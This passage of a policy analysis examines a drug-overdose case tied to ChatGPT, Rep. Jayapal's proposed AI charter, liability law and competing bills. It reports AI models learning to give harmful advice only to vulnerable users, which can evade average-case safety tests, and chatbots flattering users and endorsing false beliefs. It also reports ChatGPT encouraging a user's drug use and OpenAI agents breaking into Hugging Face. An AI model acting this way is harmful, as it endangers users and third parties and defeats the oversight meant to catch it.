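In the experiment closest to Sam's case, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained small language models in 2024 to win positive feedback from simulated users, some of whom would reward harmful advice. The models learned to give those users harmful advice. One encouraged a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. An ordinary safety test, which checks average behaviour, could easily miss the harmful advice.

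Training a model to be warm can have a similar effect even if nobody rewards bad advice. In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford retrained five models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks that included medical questions, and were more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. Versions retrained to sound cold didn't become less accurate in this way, so retraining alone wasn't the cause.

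Cheng and colleagues also found that, across 11 leading models, chatbots affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with about 1,600 people, participants who received sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. A personal conflict is much less serious than an overdose, but Sam was also asking about something he already wanted to do.

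Later work separates agreement from a pleasant manner. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a chatbot that actively affirmed people's views with a neutral one given the same instructions on tone, format and conversational style. Two of the studies also included a chatbot that challenged people. Over time, the sycophantic version made dealing with other humans feel like more work. This might help explain why someone would keep confiding in a chatbot instead of a parent, though none of the experiments looked at drug use.

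There is less evidence that longer use is harmful in itself. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each group used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and discussed personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. The researchers then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

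The hearing's argument depends on the effects of chatbots designed to draw people in, and the engaging voice was the trial's closest test of such a design. In the first version of the paper, in March 2025, the team reported some differences between the groups, but in a later revision they found no significant effect from any of the assigned conditions. The link between heavy use and loneliness remained, according to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026). But people chose how much to use the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonely people used it more.

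A smaller trial also found little effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games. After 21 days, the chatbot had made no significant difference to their social health or relationships.

These trials make it unlikely that a few weeks of light use harms the average person, but they are much less informative about someone like Sam. The roughly 300,000 messages in the larger trial average about 11 a day per participant, while Sam was sending around 45 a day by the end, after 18 months. Neither trial measured whether the chatbot gave dangerous answers.

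So there is fairly good evidence that training a chatbot to please makes bad advice more likely, but only weak evidence that keeping people talking does. Sam's logs fit this pattern, since they show ChatGPT praising his plans to take more. But the withdrawn update can't explain them, because ChatGPT gave him its advice about Xanax and cannabis in February 2025, before the update, and its last two recorded sets of advice in May, after OpenAI had removed it. If sycophancy contributed to his death, it was GPT-4o's ordinary sycophancy, which OpenAI had left in place.

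### Too little competition, or too much?

Antimonopolists argue that a company whose customers can't leave has little reason to look after them. Kak's evidence suggests that a few companies do control much of the computing power behind AI. But people choosing a chatbot in 2025 could open Gemini, Claude, Meta AI or DeepSeek in a minute and use it for free. According to the analytics company Similarweb, ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbot websites fell from about 87% to about 65% in the year to January 2026, mostly because of Gemini. That is still a very large share, but a company losing share that quickly has a strong reason to consider what its customers want.

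The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that takes money from large technology companies, told Congress in April 2025 that AI was a healthy, "highly competitive" market. Its *Testimony Before the House Judiciary Committee Regarding Artificial Intelligence Trends* (2025) said newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic were flourishing, partly because of their partnerships with Big Tech. ITIF's *Antitrust and AI* (2025) also cited Google's plan to spend $75 billion in 2025 and Amazon's to spend $100 billion as proof of a thriving industry. The newcomers' success is much better evidence of a healthy market than the spending, which is poor evidence because a handful of giants might spend just as much to keep everyone else out.

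Even if ITIF is right about competition, that doesn't make chatbots safe. Sam's parents blame a race with Google for GPT-4o's shortened safety testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess its latest models, down from months, and that people familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. The same month, OpenAI wrote into its policy on catastrophic risks that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In his October message about daily users, the head of ChatGPT said the company was facing the greatest competitive pressure it ever had.

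Competition makes companies better at giving customers what they want and can judge for themselves, but a chatbot's safety is very hard to judge. A new user can tell within minutes whether a chatbot is quick, clever and friendly, but not how it will respond to a crisis a year later. Some users also want the unsafe answer. Sam kept rewording his questions until ChatGPT answered with a dose, and he might have left a stricter chatbot for a more permissive one.

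Something similar happened with car inspections in New York State. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied about 28 million emissions tests at private garages. Drivers wanted to pass, and garages that faced more local competition passed more of them. The harm fell mostly on other people, who breathed the exhaust. Much of the harm from a bad chatbot falls on its user instead, but users who can't see the danger won't shop around to avoid it.

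Jayapal's own announcement contains this rival explanation, describing the billionaires and companies that control AI's future as "locked in a dangerous race to the bottom". Companies in a race face pressure from each other, which is nearly the opposite of a monopolist ignoring its customers.

She could reply that they are racing to become the monopolist. OpenAI's investors accept enormous losses because they hope it will dominate a huge market, and a company with that much to gain has more reason to cut corners than one selling an ordinary product. This is a good reply, and it keeps a role for monopoly as the goal of the race. But it calls for a different remedy, because adding competitors would probably make the race worse unless the government also reduced what the winner could gain or set safety rules for every company.

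Market power could also do harm through politics, because rich companies can pay to keep themselves unregulated. Jayapal makes a version of this argument when she complains about lobbyists stalling one bill at a time, and it doesn't depend on how easily customers can switch chatbots. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, but its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, rather than the established platforms. Meta set up its own groups. Breaking up Google would therefore remove only some of the industry's political money.

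### Character.AI

If monopoly were the main cause of chatbot harms, small companies' chatbots should be safer. Character.AI is the hardest case to reconcile with that argument because it was a start-up with a small market share when it faced some of the earliest and most serious allegations.

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users talk to invented characters, many of them created by other users. In 2023 the company reported that active users spent an average of more than two hours a day on the service. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. According to the witness list in Lima-Strong's transcript, she testified at the Senate's September 2025 hearing alongside Matthew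 Raine, whose family had sued OpenAI over his son's suicide.

The first three steps fit Character.AI better than they fit OpenAI. Character.AI built a product around long, emotional conversations, and it needed users' time and attachment to attract subscribers and investors. But it had no monopoly to protect it, and Google, the dominant company, was more cautious. Character.AI's founders had left Google partly because it wouldn't release a chatbot they had built there. Google had worried about safety and fairness, and Shazeer later complained that large companies thought launching anything fun was too risky for their brands.

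An antimonopolist would point out that in August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehired both founders. A company can use such a deal to take over a start-up's most valuable people without the merger review that a formal purchase would normally bring. Garcia also sued Google, arguing that it had helped to develop the technology, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed claims against both companies to go ahead. Google replied that the two companies were separate and that it had never designed or managed Character.AI's app.

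The deal is a good example of what worries Kak about Big Tech's hold over start-ups, but it can't explain Setzer's death, because he died six months before it. Google had been supplying Character.AI with cloud computing since 2023, but that doesn't show that Google chose how the chatbot talked to children.

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. By the company's count, teenagers were fewer than a tenth of its users, so the ban hurt its business but didn't end it. The company made these changes after lawsuits, press coverage and threats of legislation, without anyone changing the structure of the market.

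### Does the argument apply to OpenAI?

Jayapal criticizes Big Tech companies for using years of tracking and acquisitions to become dominant. OpenAI had no such history of tracking or acquisitions when it launched ChatGPT. Microsoft gave OpenAI money and computers, but there is no public evidence that it influenced GPT-4o's personality or asked OpenAI to have the chatbot answer drug questions.

Jayapal is more convincing when she writes that AI companies are following Big Tech's playbook. In 2025 OpenAI hired Fidji Simo, who had run the Facebook app, to lead its consumer business. It added shopping to ChatGPT, released a web browser and a video app with a social feed, and introduced advertising a few months later. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, a record of what many of them confide, and an advertising business, so it has much the same incentives as Facebook had.

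That is a good reason to worry about what ChatGPT will become. It doesn't explain what happened to Sam, who used ChatGPT before most of these changes. OpenAI may eventually count as a monopolist too, because of its large share of chatbot use, but it would have built that monopoly itself.

### Simpler explanations

OpenAI blamed the April 2025 failure mainly on a training mistake. Its engineers combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and the combination had an unintended result. This is believable, because reward signals often have unexpected effects. Training on human preferences also made models sycophantic well before anyone sold advertisements in a chatbot. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found sycophancy in five AI assistants, including their own company's, and traced it partly to people's preference for answers that agreed with them.

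ChatGPT gave Sam drug advice for much longer than one bad weekend in April, so poor testing is a better explanation than a mistake. OpenAI admitted that the checks a new model had to pass before launch did not include a test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested questions about suicide and health. Sam was not trying to hurt anyone else, and the danger grew over many conversations. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not focused on people who used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

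A company with so much money may not have tested more because it would not have had to pay for most of the harm. If courts don't hold a chatbot's maker liable for injuries, each extra month of testing costs the company money and mostly benefits other people. Senators from both parties took this view in September 2025. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, suggested that the law should treat AI as a product, and Josh Hawley wanted victims to be able to sue, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025). Their bill would deny AI companies the immunity that websites have for what their users post.

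OpenAI's actions after families began to sue support this explanation. It announced parental controls within about a week of the Raine family's lawsuit in August 2025. In October it reported that, after work with more than 170 clinicians, its newest model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in conversations about mental health emergencies. The company's owners, competitors and business model had not changed since the spring. But bad publicity arrived at the same time as the threat of damages and could have had the same effect.

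Jayapal attributes AI's risks to causes including profit motives, market structures and surveillance, but the evidence on chatbots supports the first much better than the other two. Monopolists and start-ups both seek profit, as do companies that sell advertising and those that sell subscriptions. Any company will tend to test too little if testing is expensive and somebody else bears the consequences of failure.

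### Does the market have to change?

Even if Jayapal were right about every cause, the remedy might not need to change the market. In the mid-1960s, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made about nine in ten American cars, and they had neglected safety for years. Congress left the companies intact and, in 1966, gave the government power to set safety standards for all new cars. Deaths per mile driven fell sharply over the following decades. The standards were only one of several reasons, but they worked without a more competitive industry.

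Still, chatbots are harder to test than cars, which supports Jayapal's case. A safety regulator can crash a car into a wall and measure the damage, while a chatbot behaves differently with each user and may change every few weeks. If its maker earns more when people talk for longer, regulators will have to keep catching new ways of encouraging them to do so. Removing that incentive could be easier than policing its effects. This is a reasonable argument for limiting advertising in chatbots, but a weaker one for breaking up companies, since Character.AI had the same incentive without being large.

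### What would tell the explanations apart

The most direct test would compare harmful answers from chatbots whose companies make money in different ways. Researchers could have simulated users with the same long histories, including stored memories where a chatbot has them, ask each chatbot the same questions over many sessions. Doctors would grade the replies without knowing which chatbot wrote them. If surveillance and advertising are to blame, Meta's assistant should do worse than Claude, and ChatGPT should have got worse as OpenAI came to rely more on advertising.

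The results so far don't favour that prediction. Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in all 11 models they tested, including one from Anthropic, whose customers are mostly businesses, and several with open weights, which anyone can run without a company watching. This suggests a common cause in how developers train models. But the researchers tested agreement in single replies, not dangerous advice over months, so a company's business model could still matter more in the conversations where people come to rely on a chatbot.

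Comparing companies is also unreliable because they differ in much more than how they earn money. Anthropic, for example, may give safer answers because it hires more safety researchers or because fewer teenagers use its products. OpenAI's advertising test allows a better comparison because free users saw advertisements and subscribers on the $20 plan did not. Researchers could test the same model with the same script on both types of account. But if advertising changes how OpenAI trains all its models, both groups would get equally bad answers, and researchers would have to compare them with answers from earlier models to detect the change.

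Internal records would help most with the dispute over competition. Evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing whenever a rival was about to launch would count against the claim that weak competition was the problem. The claim would be stronger if records showed that managers had calculated that unhappy users would stay because their memories were stored in ChatGPT. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from user engagement and how they test their chatbots for harm to children. Their answers would be direct evidence on the first three steps of the argument.

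A European Union directive may soon provide a test of the liability explanation. From 9 December 2026, member states must treat software as a product and hold its makers strictly liable for defects. The directive does not make the market less concentrated, so if chatbots become noticeably safer for Europeans than for Americans, liability will be the most likely reason. This comparison would miss the effect if companies improved the same model for the whole world.

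## Which remedies were proposed, and would they have helped?

The written accounts of the September hearing don't show any witness asking for a particular law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), the speakers Jayapal invited included a co-founder of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a group of Amazon workers who campaign against the company's pollution. That speaker may have wanted action on data centres or working conditions, but this is a guess.

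Three weeks earlier, in Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), Kak had called the settlement "the least they can do". She said that fines and lawsuits come after the harm, and that the country needs rules that reach "the root cause of the business model".

Jayapal published such a plan on 1 October, two weeks after her office announced the hearing. In her op-ed for The Capitol Forum, she went straight from Turner-Scott's testimony to the plan and wrote that Sam deserved that change. She did not write that the plan came out of the hearing, and she had probably drafted most of it beforehand, since two weeks is a short time to design a licensing system for a whole industry.

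### How the charter would work

The National AI Charter Act is a policy framework, which describes what a law should do but doesn't include the legal text. Jayapal called it "this bill" when she released it, but according to Broadband Breakfast, she had not introduced a bill by 28 November. A bill introduced now would lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January.

A federal charter is a government licence to operate as a certain kind of company, on conditions. The Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal says this one borrows constant supervision and structural separation from national bank charters, and testing before release from the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons.

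Every AI company would need a charter and have to renew it every ten years. A new National AI Charter Authority would decide on charters for companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would decide on the rest. Charter fees would fund the authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it.

A company would need federal approval before releasing a "high-risk" system. To get approval, it would have to show in an isolated government facility that the system was safe. Government officials and certified non-profits could continue testing the system after release. The company would also have to build in an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could trigger.

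Other conditions concern how a company governs itself. The company would have a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm. Its board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and an independent chief safety officer would report to the board. Its executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was safe and compliant. The company would also have to recognise its workers' unions and bargain with them.

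Under the framework, a company could own AI infrastructure, such as chips and data centres, or AI systems, but not both. An AI company also couldn't run a search engine or a social network, or own businesses in sectors including retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. To close loopholes, Jayapal would ban shared directors, cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundling deals.

The ban on commercial surveillance would stop AI companies from training models on data gathered by tracking people online, and Jayapal writes in the op-ed that the charter would also outlaw AI surveillance pricing. Companies would need permission to use copyrighted works, trade secrets or a person's likeness. The ban's reach depends on how "predatory" is defined, because Jayapal's office describes the forbidden practice as "predatory" commercial surveillance. A company that keeps its customers' chats to improve its product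 will argue that this isn't predatory.

Jayapal would also tax the companies' past gains from surveillance and pay the money directly to all Americans. Her op-ed calls this a Monopoly Data Tax but doesn't give a rate. A tenth of Meta's 2025 revenue, for example, would come to about $20 billion, or roughly $60 per American. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) lists taxes on data in general and on surveillance data as separate options, to be paid by model makers, platforms and data brokers. Ramzanali argues that a tax can limit a company's power as well as raise money. Under the charter, the tax would be mostly redundant as a way of limiting companies' power, because the charter would also ban the activity being taxed. If the ban worked, there would be no new gains to tax, and the payouts would shrink or stop.

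A company that refused the terms, broke them or endangered the public would have to shut down, and its executives could face criminal charges for reckless or repeated offences. The government could also order a company to split up if it used its dominance to suppress competitors or lock in users.

Finally, the charter would leave federal, state and local laws in place, specify how they apply to AI, and make breaking them a charter violation. A company that lost a case under a state consumer protection law could therefore put its licence at risk as well as pay the state's penalty.

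### Arguments for one comprehensive licence

Jayapal's main argument is that lobbyists stall single-issue bills. Under her plan, a company couldn't operate without a charter, so lobbyists could no longer protect a large company by keeping Congress from acting.

She also argues that single-issue laws leave gaps, and Sam's case is an example. States have most readily passed chatbot laws that protect children or people at risk of suicide. California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, requires operators of companion chatbots to have crisis protocols, parental controls and outside audits of child safety, according to Lau and colleagues. Sam was an adult who didn't want to die. But the chatbot protections Jayapal lists in her op-ed are also for children, and they cover emotional dependence, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Her charter could therefore cover a case like Sam's only through its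 general duty to prevent harm.

A better argument for a licence is that AI companies are racing each other and can't easily agree to slow down. When Amodei and Altman both promised in September to do so, four subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating. The suit may fail, but the risk of such suits makes an agreement harder. If the government required all the companies to wait for approval, none would have to trust a competitor to wait, and complying with the law wouldn't be illegal coordination.

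The Trump administration chose a voluntary accord, which the leaders of six AI and chip companies signed with the president on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. These measures are sensible, and the charter contains some of them, but a company can abandon a voluntary accord when keeping it becomes expensive.

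### Objections to the charter

The framework doesn't define "AI company". Broadband Breakfast points out that the definition would decide which businesses need charters and what they must separate. OpenAI would clearly need a charter, but it is harder to say whether a hospital that adapts an open model to summarise its records would. A broad definition would cover much of the economy, and a narrow one would encourage companies to reorganise to avoid it.

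It is surprising that a plan based on banking would send the largest companies to Congress, because national banks get their charters from an agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Congress used to charter individual banks itself, with bad results. It gave the Second Bank of the United States a 20-year charter in 1816, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal in 1832 after a fight that became the main issue in that year's election.

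The number of votes would also be a problem. In August 2025 the research company CB Insights counted 498 private AI companies worldwide worth at least $1 billion, while Congress passed fewer than 300 laws in 2023 and 2024 combined. Congress could approve companies in batches, but each would still need political support. OpenAI could afford to lobby for it, but a newcomer that had just passed $1 billion might face established rivals lobbying against its charter with the same stalling tactics that Jayapal complains about.

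Smaller companies would not have to go through Congress, but they would still have to pay fees, certify their compliance every quarter and find three specialist board members. Large companies can spread such costs over far more customers, which is how privacy law ended up helping Google in Europe. Jayapal expects the charter to "allow alternative responsible AI models to emerge". That could happen if separation shrinks the largest companies. But if separation failed and the other requirements remained, the charter would shield those companies from smaller competitors, contrary to Jayapal's aim.

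The shutdown requirement would hurt open-weight models most, because their developers can't switch off copies that people have already downloaded. Without an exemption, those developers couldn't comply, and a source of cheap competition would disappear, although Americans could probably still download Chinese models from abroad.

Free speech law is another obstacle. American courts are very suspicious of laws that require a licence to publish. They also distrust laws that single out particular content, even to protect children. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and a rule against showing children "eating disorder content" would invite a similar challenge. The companies might not win, because courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as their speech. In May 2025 the judge in the case over Sewell Setzer's death declined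 to decide that it did, at least at that stage. Rules about how a company tests its product are much safer legally than rules about what the product may write.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) makes a more general objection to a different sweeping bill, drafted by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It argues that the bill would do irreparable damage to American technological leadership, partly because it declares that training on copyrighted work is never "fair use", the legal exception that AI companies rely on. Jayapal's permission rule would have much the same effect as that clause. The objection has some force because foreign competitors wouldn't have to follow the rule, but it is an argument against one clause, not against licensing.

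Banking also shows the limits of a charter, since constant oversight does little good if examiners don't act on what they find. Government examiners supervised Wells Fargo closely while its staff opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The Comptroller's office later admitted that its examiners had learned of 700 whistleblower complaints in 2010 and had not followed them up properly.

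When regulators did act against Wells Fargo, in 2018, the Federal Reserve stopped the bank from growing until it had reformed, and lifted the limit only in 2025. Closing the bank would have hurt millions of customers. A charter authority would find it just as hard to shut down a company whose chatbot hundreds of millions of people use, and the company would know it. A limit on new users or new models would be a more believable threat than the shutdown that Jayapal emphasises.

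### Could Google or OpenAI be split up?

Separation would split Google into at least three companies, because it designs chips, runs data centres, trains the Gemini models and owns the dominant search engine. Amazon would have to separate its models from both its shop and its cloud. Microsoft would have to sell its stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google would have to sell theirs in Anthropic. The two developers would gain the independence that Kak says they lack, but lose some of their richest investors.

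The ban on AI companies taking part in search could also cover OpenAI, because ChatGPT searches the web to answer questions. Many people would call web search an improvement to a chatbot rather than a conflict of interest.

Jayapal also proposed separation in 2021, when she introduced the Ending Platform Monopolies Act. The bill would have stopped dominant online platforms from owning businesses that created conflicts of interest. It had Republican support and passed the House Judiciary Committee, but the full House never voted on it, even though Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency.

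Courts have also been reluctant. In April 2025, federal judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised both the software that websites use to manage their advertising space and the exchange where that space is auctioned. Google had tied the two together. The Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell the exchange and, in stages, possibly the software. Google offered instead to change its conduct, mainly by letting competing software work with its exchange on better terms.

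This was a strong case for a break-up. The government had already proved that the company broke the law by using one business to favour another, which is the problem separation is meant to solve. According to Lau and colleagues, the court nevertheless refused to break up the business in September 2026.

At closing arguments in November 2025, Brinkema expressed concern about delay. An order to sell would probably have to wait for Google's appeal, while new rules of conduct could start much sooner. A sale would also require a buyer and a way to move the technology without breaking it for the websites that depend on it. The government answered that a company that has cheated will look for ways around a conduct order, and that a sale removes its reason to try.

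Judges also ask whether a break-up fits the offence. In 2001 an appeals court threw out an order to split Microsoft in two and told the lower court to look for a clearer link between the company's illegal conduct and its market power. Judge Mehta reasoned similarly in 2025 when he let Google keep its Chrome browser, writing that the government had "overreached" because Google hadn't used Chrome to impose its illegal restraints.

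Congress doesn't have to meet that test. In 1933 it made banks choose between taking deposits and dealing in securities, without proving that any bank had broken the law. J.P. Morgan's securities business became Morgan Stanley. The Google ruling therefore doesn't show that Jayapal's plan would be illegal, but it does suggest that the plan would be slow and complicated. The judge wouldn't risk separating a single advertising exchange, and Jayapal wants to separate chips, data centres, models and search engines throughout the industry.

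### Lawsuits by families and states

Families like Sam's can already bring product liability suits, but a clearer law would help because they must first persuade a court that a chatbot is a product. In September 2025, Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in the Senate. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over defective design or a failure to warn.

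Blackburn's draft would also allow such claims. PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal 'Framework'* (2026) reports that developers would be liable for defective designs and unreasonably dangerous products, and that state attorneys general would keep their power to enforce child protection measures. So a conservative Republican and an antimonopoly Democrat agree on much about who should pay when a chatbot hurts someone, though they disagree about the structure of the market.

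State attorneys general can act without waiting for Congress to pass a law or for an injured family to sue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and has since asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Such an order would be close to a licence condition. Eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix. They accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people planning suicide or violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

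These suits avoid the hardest part of the Turner-Scott case. In a consumer protection case, a state can often win by showing that a company misled its customers, without proving that the deception caused a particular death. The state can seek penalties for each violation and changes to the product. According to Democracy Now!, the Meta settlement included at least $12 billion and design changes for underage users. But it came nearly five years after Frances Haugen leaked Meta's research on teenagers, which supports Kak's complaint about timing.

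The Los Angeles Times reported California's suit against OpenAI in November in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. That suit instead concerns the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state argues that weak safeguards made the attack foreseeable. Together the suits cover chatbots that hurt their users and agents that attack third parties, two of the dangers Jayapal wants a single law to address.

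### Competing bills in Congress

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by the week of the hearing, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published in early December by the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals for regulating the most advanced models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

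The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, is the mildest, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would go further and require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

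The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. That would help Hugging Face but might not help the Turner-Scott family, because Sam was ChatGPT's user and not a third party.

In July, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia offered a package of bills nearly as broad as Jayapal's plan, covering infrastructure, competition, safety, jobs and national security (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *A Framework for America's AI Future*, 2026). Its safety proposal would create the first federal requirement that companies give the government access to their most advanced models before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Access would give the government less power than approval, because an official who finds a problem may only be able to report it. But Warner's package shows that a legislator can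 address AI's problems together without breaking up the companies.

The parties disagree most clearly over state laws. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Blackburn argues for a single national standard with a duty of care to protect children. Her draft would override state AI laws, according to MeriTalk. The Great American AI Act, another draft, would block some state rules on developers for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the act would spare laws of general applicability and laws on companion chatbots. Product liability laws are generally applicable, so families could probably keep suing under them.

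The administration's recommendations would require less of the companies. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House urged Congress to make sure national security agencies have the expertise to understand advanced models, partly by consulting the developers. It also recommended grants and tax incentives to help small businesses use AI.

In its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (13 November 2026), the AI Now Institute objected that the bill would override the few means that local, state and tribal authorities have to hold Big Tech accountable. It called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the industry. The bill mainly concerns data centres, but the objection fits Jayapal's plan well because she would add federal rules to state ones, though companies would then have to follow both.

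### What each rule would have required in Sam Nelson's case

These remedies are easiest to compare using a timeline of Sam's case. Suppose a charter, a strict liability rule and a release-approval rule had each been in force by the start of 2024, and that the allegations in the parents' complaint are true. On 9 April 2024, ChatGPT was still refusing to answer Sam's questions about drugs. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May, after about a week of safety testing. By December, ChatGPT was comparing drugs for him. Sam died on 31 May 2025.

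Under a release-approval rule, OpenAI would have needed approval for GPT-4o before releasing it, which it did on 13 May 2024. A regulator would probably have wanted more than a week of testing, and during the delay Sam would have been using an older model that was more likely to refuse. But the regulator would probably have approved GPT-4o in the end, because rules of this kind are mostly about catastrophes such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and OpenAI's own assessment in August 2024 rated GPT-4o a low risk for both. OpenAI also kept updating the model after its release. Unless each significant update needed approval too, the rule would have required nothing more of OpenAI in the year before Sam died.

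A liability rule wouldn't have required anything on any of those dates. OpenAI could still have released GPT-4o after a week, or a day, and the parents could have sued only after their son died. But even before the death, the fear of having to pay for overdoses would have given OpenAI a reason to test how its chatbot talked about drugs over many months, including in ways no regulator had thought of. The company might also have chosen the cheaper option of making the chatbot refuse every drug question. The parents would still have had to prove that the advice contributed to the death, but they wouldn't have had to argue about whether ChatGPT was a product.

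The charter would have required the most. OpenAI was worth more than $80 billion in early 2024, so it would have needed a vote of Congress to operate. If GPT-4o counted as high-risk, it would also have needed federal approval before its release on 13 May. That approval would have had the same weakness as any other release test. Altman or his colleagues would then have signed about four quarterly safety certifications before Sam died. The certifications would have helped only if someone at OpenAI knew about the drug advice or had a duty to look for it.

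The charter's most useful provision in Sam's case is the testing of systems already in use. A certified non-profit could have asked ChatGPT the same drug questions every month, in both short and long conversations, and might have noticed between April and December 2024 that it was starting to give advice instead of refusing. Campaign groups can already run such tests, but the charter would have given a regulator the power to make OpenAI fix the fault.

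The emergency shutdown wouldn't have prevented Sam's overdose, because it turns off a whole system and no inspector was reading Sam's conversation at 12:21 in the morning. Separation and the surveillance ban wouldn't have changed ChatGPT's answers directly. They could have helped only very indirectly, by depriving OpenAI of Microsoft's money and perhaps delaying or preventing GPT-4o's release.

Jayapal also complains in the op-ed that ChatGPT didn't alert the authorities when Sam wrote that he was having trouble breathing. The published accounts of his logs describe nausea, blurred vision and hiccups, but don't quote him complaining about his breathing. An alert would also be hard to reconcile with her views on privacy. To send help, OpenAI would have to scan private conversations for signs of danger and know where the user was. A ban on commercial surveillance could allow this, since the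 purpose would be safety, but OpenAI would still be collecting very sensitive information about its users.

The part of the charter most likely to help Sam doesn't depend on the parts about monopoly. Congress could require continuous testing and create a clear right to sue without changing who owns Google and OpenAI. Jayapal would reply that lobbyists would stall those bills too. She may be right, but they would find it even easier to unite the whole industry against a bill that broke most of it up.

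### What changes on 3 January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers from that day, which will give their committee chairs subpoena power, but passing a law will be much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. In September he called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" and promised his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry. A charter that could close OpenAI has very little chance of becoming law before he leaves office in January 2029.

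The chair of the House antitrust subcommittee will strongly influence whether Jayapal's ideas get an official hearing. *Rep. Becca Balint Eyes Top Position on the House Antitrust Subcommittee* (Facundo, 2026) reported in October, citing sources, that Balint, of Vermont, wants the job. She favours aggressive enforcement and new laws. She is the subcommittee's second-ranking Democrat, and the most senior, Jerrold Nadler of New York, is retiring.

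Facundo names Lou Correa of California as a possible obstacle. Correa was the senior Democrat on the subcommittee before Nadler and has strongly opposed antitrust bills aimed at Big Tech. The same sources doubted that he would run, and Facundo expects business groups to look for another candidate against Balint. A Democratic majority would not necessarily favor antimonopoly policy.

Unlike Jayapal in September, a sympathetic chair could call Altman to testify under oath and have the committee demand OpenAI's records of how it tested GPT-4o and what it knew about the drug advice. The chair could also invite the companies' defenders, whose questions and evidence would test the argument properly.

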